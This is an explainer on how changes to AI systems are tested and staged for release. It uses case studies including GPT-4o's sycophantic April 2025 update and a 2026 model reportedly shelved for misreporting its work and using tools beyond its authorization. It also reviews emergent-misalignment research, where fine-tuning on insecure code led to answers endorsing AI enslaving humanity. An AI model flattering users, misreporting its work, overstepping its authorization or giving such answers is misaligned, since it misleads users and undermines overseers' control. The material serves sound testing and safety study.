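# Sandbox testing and staged rollout of changes to AI systems

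## How a change to a learned system is tested and released

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a spam filter, speech recogniser or chatbot. The term covers the trained model and the prompts, tools and serving code around it. The people who run these systems often change them, for example by retraining the model, rewording an instruction or moving to faster hardware. Nobody can tell everything a change will do just by inspecting it. Engineers therefore test the new version in an isolated environment (sandbox testing) and then release it to a few users before the rest (staged rollout).

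Throughout, "production" means the live system and the traffic it receives, and a "candidate" is the changed version a team is considering for release.

### What there is to change

A change is any modification that can alter the system's outputs. The usual places to make one are these:

- Weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A photo app replaces its face-grouping model with a newly trained one.
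- Training data are the examples the model learns from. A mail provider adds last month's reported spam to its filter's examples.
- A reward signal is a score that makes some outputs more likely in training and others less likely. The maker of a summarising tool starts giving extra points to summaries that mention dates.
- The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages. A hotel tells its booking assistant to reply in the guest's language.
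- Settings are adjustable values outside the weights. A bank lowers the fraud score at which it blocks a card payment.
- Tools are outside programs that the model can call. A travel assistant gains a timetable search.
- Routing determines which model receives which request. A homework helper sends arithmetic to a small, cheap model and essays to a large one.
- Serving code is the software that runs the model for users. An engineer switches it to a less precise number format to get answers out faster.

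Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, expresses a system's behaviour as a function of its whole configuration, which consists of code, data, input definitions, weights, prompt and computing environment. Two systems with identical weights can therefore behave differently, and a team that has archived only its code cannot reproduce its system's past behaviour.

### Why ordinary tests are not enough

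For most inputs to a learned component, nobody has written down a right answer, and often several answers would do. So testers can't check every output against a known answer the way a programmer can with a function that calculates sales tax. In place of a complete specification, Alenezi describes a set of test inputs, a list of measures and a limit for each measure. A candidate is acceptable if it stays within every limit. Because the test covers only a sample of inputs, its result can be wrong. Alenezi calls a test sound at level δ if the chance of passing an unacceptable candidate is at most δ. This guarantee covers only the measures included in the test.

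Outputs also vary from run to run. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random, so the same question can get a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. Some variation remains even with the random draw switched off. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round as they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, which can depend on what other requests the machine is handling at the same time. Wu and Xu gave one small language model 500 questions, first singly and then in batches of 50, with the same weights throughout. The most likely first token changed on five questions. This would barely affect an average score, but a different first token affects everything the model writes after it.

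The third difficulty is that one set of weights serves every task. In an ordinary program, the tax function and the address form are separate, so a programmer can repair the first and mostly leave the second alone. Training that improves a chatbot's French grammar changes weights that its answers about refunds and recipes also depend on, and the tester has no separate grammar component to inspect.

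### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is an early statement of the problem. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work they face later because they moved quickly. The paper argues that learned systems build up their own kinds of technical debt, which are hard to find because they sit in the system as a whole rather than in any line of code. One kind is entanglement. A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input may change how the model uses all the others. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they apply it to training settings, data selection and "essentially every other possible tweak" as well as to inputs.

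For example, suppose a shop trains a model with three inputs on three past support tickets to predict how many minutes a ticket will take.

| Ticket | Earlier messages | Order numbers quoted | Attachments | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Training adjusts one weight per column to make the weighted sum equal the minutes. The only exact solution is 2 minutes per earlier message, 4 per order number and 6 per attachment.

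An engineer notices that the message count has been leaving out messages from the phone app, and corrects it. Ticket A's count rises from 1 to 3, and nothing else in the table changes. After retraining, the weights are 1 for messages, 3 for order numbers and 7 for attachments. The weight on messages had to fall because ticket A now has three of them and still took six minutes. The weight on attachments then had to rise to keep the prediction for ticket C at eight minutes, and the weight on order numbers had to fall to keep the prediction for ticket B, which also has an attachment, at ten. The correction to the message count has therefore changed predictions even for tickets with no earlier messages. The prediction for a ticket with only two attachments has gone from 12 minutes to 14. Both versions fit the three training tickets perfectly, so a test on those tickets would find no difference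 between them.

The correction was also an improvement. Sculley and colleagues specifically warn that if a model has been fitted to a faulty input, silently correcting that input can make the model's predictions worse.

Taken literally, the rule is too strong. If the three columns had been statistically unrelated before and after the correction, the other two weights could have stayed the same. Sculley and colleagues answer that inputs are never really independent, which is fair for most real data. The rule is therefore a reason to check everywhere for side effects, but it doesn't show how large they will be. They suggest monitoring predictions separately for different slices of the data, since an average can stay level while one group of cases gets worse.

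Adding an instruction to a system prompt does not change the model's weights. But the model computes each word from all the text before it, so an instruction about answer length can also affect the tone or what the answer leaves out.

### One instruction, followed through the stages

A shop that sells kitchen appliances runs a support chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds. Customers find its replies long-winded, so the team proposes adding one line to the system prompt telling it to answer in three sentences or fewer. The shop and its figures are invented.

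The first step is an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of inputs run before any user sees the candidate. The team has 400 saved questions, each with the facts that a good answer must contain. The old version gets 360 right and the candidate gets 364. The candidate fixes 20 wrong answers but introduces 16 negative flips, which are inputs that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Most of the flips concern pressure cookers, where the safety warning used to come in the fourth sentence. This is a regression, something the new version does worse than the old one, which did it acceptably. The team rewrites its instruction to exempt safety warnings.

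The saved questions cover only what somebody thought to save. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers and found that many keep adding failures from live use to their test sets for this reason. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may alter its behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, includes evaluation awareness among the reasons for also measuring systems after release.

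Because the chatbot can also act, the team needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it. This one has a copy of the order database filled with made-up customers and a refund tool that moves no money. Testers play confused, angry and dishonest customers. They discover that the candidate, which now gives shorter replies, sometimes skips the question "Shall I go ahead?" and refunds at once. Discovering this on the real payment system would have been expensive. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, similarly warns that artificial traffic on a billing system might start charging actual credit cards. The sandbox still lacks real customers, who write things that no tester would invent.

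In a replay test, the team runs the candidate on recorded real inputs and examines its new outputs. It takes 5,000 past conversations, cuts each one off after a customer's message and has the candidate write the next reply. The team finds that some customers ask four questions in one message, and three sentences are too few to answer them all. The method works for only one reply at a time, because the customer's next recorded message responds to the old reply and the rest of the recording no longer fits the new one.

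The next step is a shadow test, in which the candidate runs on live inputs beside the current version while the team logs its outputs without using them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. Because the candidate handles current questions at their actual volume, the test reveals delays and costs that a recording would miss. The two versions need to be separate. If both can reach the refund tool, a customer can get two refunds. Google notes that if they share a cache (a store of recent results), the speed measurements become worthless. Customers don't see the shadow replies, so they can't react to them. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the Shankar interviews, concludes that shadow running cannot evaluate a product that depends on those reactions, such as a recommender.

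A canary is a first release to a small share of users or traffic, and it is the first time real people receive the candidate's answers. The team widens the release only if the measurements stay acceptable. Google's chapter illustrates the benefit with a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. The team has to count failures separately for each version, because 1% in the total could be mistaken for ordinary noise.

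Google's example is a web service that reports an error when it fails. A chatbot produces no error when it omits a warning, so the shop has to track signals such as requests for a human and have staff read a sample of replies. The shop will probably still miss rare faults. At 4,000 conversations a day, a 5% canary handles 200, so a fault that affects one conversation in 5,000 would appear about once every 25 days.

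Once the canary has shown that nothing obvious is broken, an A/B test can measure whether customers are better off by randomly giving users the old or the new version. The two methods use much the same machinery, but sources disagree on how different they are. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", while *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises keeping them separate because a canary is meant to detect breakage and should finish in minutes or hours, whereas an A/B test checks a hypothesis and can take days. The distinction is harder to maintain for a chatbot, because some breakage is slow to appear.

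The shop gives the new version to half its customers for two weeks and keeps the other half on the old one. Conversations in the new group end sooner, which could mean that people got their answer or that they gave up, so the team also counts calls to the telephone helpline. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends A/B tests for every model change but tells engineers to check the assumptions first, including that the groups are independent. Here they may not be, because both groups share the helpline. If the new version's short answers lead more people to call, the queue grows for both groups and the old version looks worse than it is.

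At full release everyone gets the candidate, so there is no longer a comparison group. The team can then only compare results from before and after the release, which Google considers risky because so much else changes over time, including the day of the week.

Monitoring, the measurement of the system in use, starts with the canary and continues after full release. It can detect drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers. For example, in November the shop begins selling gas hobs, and customers ask about installation, which takes more than three sentences to explain safely. The instruction to keep answers short was acceptable in June but no longer is, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Sculley and colleagues also recommend limits on actions, such as an alarm when refunds in an hour exceed a ceiling.

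The last resort is a rollback, which returns production to the earlier version. It is often the only stage that outsiders notice, as with ChatGPT's April 2025 update, which was withdrawn within days. The shop's rollback could cause problems even though it only deletes one line, because a colleague has since rewritten the chatbot's help articles to suit short replies, and nobody has tested the old prompt with the new articles. For this reason, Alenezi argues that a team should roll back the whole configuration. Drift also complicates the decision. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic may be shifting while the team compares versions, and that a retrained model may carry the damage from the data that prompted the retraining. The earlier version may suit the questions customers asked a season ago.

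The order of the stages is not fixed, and teams skip or merge some of them. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a safety-critical controller should not be fully released until the team has tested both the monitoring and the rollback. The same rule applies to many other learned systems.

| Stage | Real inputs? | Do outputs reach anyone? | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
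|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Sometimes; a fixed set | Testers only | Regressions on known questions | Failures nobody thought to include |
| Sandbox | Usually invented | Testers only | Harmful actions, responses to abuse | Behaviour among real users and systems |
| Replay test | Yes, recorded | Testers only | Failures on the variety of past requests | How the user would have replied; new kinds of request |
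| Shadow test | Yes, live | No, logged only | Speed, cost and differences on current traffic | Users' reactions |
| Canary | Yes, live | A small share of users | Frequent or obvious faults in use | Rare faults and slow effects |
| A/B test | Yes, live | Users in the new-version group | Average effect on the chosen measures | Harms outside those measures |
| Full release | Yes, live | All users | Effects of scale | What the old version would have done meanwhile |
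| Monitoring | Yes, live | All users of the released version | Drift, rare faults, misuse | Problems that no measure or complaint picks up |
| Rollback | Yes, live | All users, from the old version | Whether the trouble stops | A certain cause, if the inputs changed too |

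## ChatGPT's April 2025 update, withdrawn within days

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many had begun asking it for deeply personal advice.

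The update had passed offline evaluations, safety checks and an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes these stages and explains why none of them stopped the release. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, likens OpenAI's post to a good "outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails. However, the post is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

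### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers typically test many small training adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate it for release.

The training starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Engineers first train it further on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts and training adjusts it according to a set of reward signals. These signals concern whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The engineers decide how much each signal counts.

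The April candidate combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of the thumbs data, which OpenAI had been collecting for a couple of years. It may not have been entirely new, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, mentions thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps only the signal's form or weight had changed.

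### What the reviewers saw

The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The candidate generally did well on them, including those that tested behaviour.

The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model could pass them and still encourage an angry user to act rashly. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. It reports no safety failure for this candidate, which went on to the A/B test, which OpenAI runs only after its safety checks.

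Experienced staff also talked to the candidate model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some noticed a change in tone and style and said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the candidate model. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use suggested that they liked it.

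No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as mirroring the user and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. A basic test would not have been hard to build. Testers could have shown the model the same weak poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compared the verdicts. If the verdicts differed more in the new version than in the old one, the team would have had a measure of increased sycophancy to weigh against the update's good results.

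Without such a number, OpenAI had to choose whether to trust favourable measurements or a few uneasy testers. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and it now says this was the wrong decision. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

That judgement is easier to make afterwards. The testers had complained about style, which is a weak reason to hold back a release that users appear to prefer. OpenAI also doesn't say how many earlier candidates felt slightly off to someone but turned out to be fine, so readers can't tell how reliable the testers' unease usually was. But OpenAI could have acted on it without cancelling the release. It could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and had other staff compare the old and new answers without knowing which was which.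 That would have taken days and might have produced firmer evidence than the testers' impressions.

### How harmless changes can combine

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. For instance, the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

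Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5. The engineers are considering adding two more signals, one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and one that rewards answers suited to what the chatbot remembers about the user. The points are invented, and OpenAI has not said that its memory change involved a reward.

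| Signals in use | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8 | 5 | Candid |
| Main and thumbs | 8 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Candid |
| Main and memory | 8 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 3 = 8 | Candid |
| All three | 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | Flattering |

The main signal scores the candid answer three points higher throughout. Either addition alone cuts that lead to one point, so an engineer who tests only one still sees the model point out the flaw in the plan. With both additions, the candid answer scores lower than the alternative.

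Testing each change separately cannot rule out problems that appear only when changes are combined, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A team can test five changes separately in five runs. But each change can be either in or out, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. Besides the old model and the five versions with a single change, there are 26 versions with two or more changes, and the separate tests cover none of them. With 20 changes there are more than a million versions. Nobody tests them all, because each one needs its own training run.

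A team doesn't need to test all 32 versions to decide on a release, though, because it intends to ship only the one with every change, and OpenAI did evaluate that version. The number of combinations explains why testing the changes individually gave no warning, but not why the final review missed the problem. The lack of a sycophancy test explains that better. A team with such a test would have caught the bad combination without testing the other 31.

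Finding the cause afterwards is harder, because removing changes from the full version one at a time may not isolate it. In the example above, removing either the thumbs signal or the memory signal restores the candid answer, so the fault can't be attributed to one of them alone. OpenAI says that each change may have played a part and that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. A reward can also cause problems without any other changes, as OpenAI later found when one meant for a single ChatGPT personality altered the others.

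### Why users' approval was a poor check

The A/B test should have been the check that caught the problem, since it tested the combined model with real users. It failed because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded.

The new signal taught the model to write answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If the training works at all, the candidate will do well on that count, however it earns those ratings. In the business plan example, the old version points out the flaw, and some disappointed users press thumbs-down. The new version calls the plan bold and gets a thumbs-up, which looks like an improvement in the A/B results. The user may discover the flaw months later, when the money is gone and there is no way to give that feedback.

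A larger test would not have helped, because the problem was what OpenAI was measuring. More users would have made the result less subject to chance, but OpenAI would only have been more confident in the same wrong answer.

Dropping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the A/B test would not have been enough either, because OpenAI's other two measures, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also depend on how much people enjoy the answers. Somebody who compares two answers may well pick the one that agrees with them, and people may return more often to a chatbot that praises them. An independent check would have to use something other than users' reactions, such as a sycophancy test or a review by people with no stake in the conversation.

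In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible, but long-term satisfaction is slow to measure, which is awkward for a company that releases a major update every few months. It can also fail to reveal bad advice, because some people stay happy with bad advice for years.

### The prompt fix and the rollback

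OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Over the next two days staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

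OpenAI did its two days of monitoring after everyone had the update, so by the time the evidence was clear, it was too late to confine the problem to a small group. If the rollout had paused at 5% over the weekend, the new version would have reached roughly 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. A group of 25 million users would still have been enough to generate plenty of complaints, but these might have taken longer to stand out if 19 users in 20 were still getting the old model.

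The two remedies worked at different speeds because they acted on different parts of the system. An operator can reword a system prompt without retraining or replacing the model, and OpenAI said that doing so quickly mitigated much of the harm. But the new prompt left the weights unchanged, and training had already made flattery more likely. An instruction can counteract that tendency without removing it. A prompt edit is also a change to the system, and one made late on a Sunday night is unlikely to be tested as thoroughly as an ordinary release.

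The rollback removed the cause, but OpenAI needed a day to carry it out without making the service unstable or introducing new faults. Restoring the old weights also removed any improvements the update had made, along with the flattery. Neither remedy could help people who had already acted on the responses they received over the weekend.

An operator therefore has reason to prepare both. The prompt change buys time and the rollback ends the problem.

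### What OpenAI promised, and what happened in September 2026

OpenAI's account of 2 May ends with a list of changes to its process. The main ones were these:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a rough measure or the testers' judgement, and even if the A/B test looked good.
- Spot checks by staff would count for more in the final decision.
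- The release process would include tests for sycophancy, and OpenAI would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- In some cases, users who volunteered could try a candidate before its release and comment on it directly.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to find it fairly subtle.

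The first promise is the most important, because it could require OpenAI to give up a product. A good test of it came 17 months later, when the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it did poorly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want of it, and it had regressed in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It would also press on with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

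OpenAI confirmed the decision. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

OpenAI's deception tests mostly tracked progress in April 2025, but by September 2026 they had helped to stop a model more capable than the one it would have replaced. OpenAI had also begun testing models earlier. Its safety overview of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model has to pass before the company's own staff can work with it, whereas the 2025 review dealt with candidates for public release.

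The harder part of OpenAI's promise, to listen to uneasy testers even when the measurements are good, as they were in 2025, remains largely untested. In 2026 the tests themselves came out badly, so OpenAI did not have to overrule a good score because of someone's impression. It is also unclear how much the 2026 decision owed to the lesson of 2025. Zeff places it after a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue, which would have made any developer more careful about a model that exceeds its instructions.

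Jain also described a difficulty that resembles the one in the GPT-4o case. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is annoying, but one that never gives up may do things that nobody authorized. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes remarks from the Journal in which Jain called this a trade-off and said that developers have to find the right line between the two. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily but overstepped more. OpenAI has not said that one change caused the other, but a team that tested only for laziness would have seen the improvement and missed the regression.

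OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that month, sets out a process in which OpenAI uses sandboxes during research, then runs alignment tests and closely monitors a model while staff use it, and only then releases it to the public.

OpenAI still makes all of these decisions itself. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o case gives that argument some support, since OpenAI had a warning from its own staff and a commercial reason to prefer the favorable test results. An outside regulator would not have had that commercial reason, but it would probably have approved the update too if it had relied on the same evaluations and A/B test.

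## A reward for one ChatGPT personality that changed the others

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality for its answers, and until March 2026 one of the choices was "Nerdy". OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, even for users who had never selected Nerdy. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces this habit to a reward signal for the Nerdy personality.

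A stray mention of a goblin does little harm, but the word is easy to count, so OpenAI could follow the side effect of a single reward through several models. A side effect such as flattery would be much harder to follow.

### A habit that no test was looking for

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before the launch, and it did not find the increases alarming at the time.

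An ordinary offline evaluation was unlikely to catch this. It scores each answer separately, and an explanation of income tax can be correct even if it compares a deduction to a little goblin. The problem is visible only across many answers. A team could look for it by giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing how often each word appears. They wouldn't have to guess the word in advance, but someone would still have to decide which differences matter. When OpenAI later searched for other creatures, it counted raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

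### How OpenAI found the cause

A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split its production traffic by the personality each user selected. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the models had merely picked up an internet fashion.

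The split did not show whether training had caused the mentions. The Nerdy personality comes from a system prompt, which told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A prompt like that might produce a few goblin mentions by itself. But it couldn't explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from users without that prompt.

OpenAI therefore examined answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, along with their scores. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Using the same task matters because fantasy stories mention goblins more often than sorting programs do, and the two may also receive different scores for unrelated reasons. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the answers containing either word higher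 in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

If these words had no effect on the reward, answers containing them should score higher in roughly half the datasets, so 76.2% is a clear tilt. This doesn't prove that the word itself raised the score, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. A stricter test would take one answer, replace "goblin" with "nuisance" and score both versions. Training would make the word more common in either case, so the distinction made little difference to users.

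### From the reward to the next model

To find out why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked how often answers mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 40 in every 1,000 Nerdy answers and 1 in every 1,000 ordinary answers mention a goblin at first. If training triples the Nerdy rate to 120 in 1,000, the ordinary rate rises to about 3 in 1,000, so goblins are still rare in ordinary answers.

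Because the personalities share one set of weights, training can make mentions of goblins more likely after the Nerdy prompt partly by making them more likely everywhere. The Nerdy reward did not discourage this, because it never scored ordinary answers.

OpenAI describes a loop that can then carry such a habit further:

1. The reward gives playful answers higher scores.
2. Some of those answers contain a goblin, so training strengthens the word along with the playfulness.
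3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it is given.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily, and its own answers may become examples in turn.

After the fourth step, the habit no longer depends on the reward, because a later model can learn it from the examples even if nobody has rewarded playfulness in months.

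OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it inherited the habit. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

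A rollback doesn't fix this kind of damage, because it leaves the example answers in place for the next round of training. To undo a reward completely, a team has to know which examples came from models trained with it, so it needs to record which model wrote each example and under what prompt.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction appeared twice and forbade talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The tendency remained in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention creatures freely.

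### Training on insecure code

OpenAI reconstructed this account afterwards. It does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have been the cleanest test. Academic researchers have made controlled comparisons of this kind with a more worrying behaviour.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported their experiments in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code containing security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for the holes, and the answers did not warn them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

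According to a summary by Nature Asia, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

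Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing which ones gave interesting results. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is probably a better guide to how the model behaves on questions nobody has hand-picked.

The original experiments also included two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe:

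| Training set | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment in the original tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a program | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same help | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The secure set shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. The educational set has the same answers as the insecure one, so insecure code alone can't be the cause either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference is what the answers imply about the assistant. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program suggests bad intentions, but supplying one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

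### When the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each on both secure and insecure code and repeating everything with a second random seed (a different starting point for the random choices in training). Only two of the 12 became broadly misaligned on both seeds, and three more did so on one seed. Those two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training lowered alignment in all four models it tested, but these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models of 235 and 397 billion weights, so the results are compatible. A team that first tries a training change on a small, cheap model may therefore miss a side effect that would appear in a larger one.

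The misalignment also tended to appear late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during its 40 or so training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with no measurable misalignment, but misalignment then rose sharply. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. But Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points by testing the saved copies for misalignment, so early stopping is a good remedy for a side effect that a team already measures. It would not have helped OpenAI with goblins in 2025, because nobody was counting them then.

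A model can do well on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to write its answer as Python text, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. That model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

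The educational control had the same weakness in one model. GPT-4.1 trained on that data did well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the tester presented the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. So a legitimate reason for the insecure code may sometimes limit the bad behaviour to similar requests without preventing it.

A team that trains one personality has to look for two kinds of failure. Mentions of goblins spread from the Nerdy personality into ordinary answers, so testing only with the Nerdy prompt would not have shown that they had spread. With the fish recipes, the bad behaviour stayed close to its original setting, so general questions didn't reveal it. The team needs to test with the personality's prompt, without it, and with requests that merely resemble the training examples.

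### Why it happens

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some explanations treat a chatbot's usual manner as one of several characters, or personas, that the model can produce. Training on sabotage would then strengthen a malicious persona, which would also shape answers about other subjects. As evidence, researchers have recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) under an "evil" and a "kind" system prompt and used the difference to define a persona direction. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models broadly along such directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such work depends on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations. It instead examines whether the model already represented the training data and the supposedly unrelated questions similarly before fine-tuning.

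*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in overlapping directions for the training prompts and the test questions. The model's activations before fine-tuning also helped predict how well aligned its later answers would be. If this proves reliable, testers could identify the questions most likely to draw misaligned answers before training begins.

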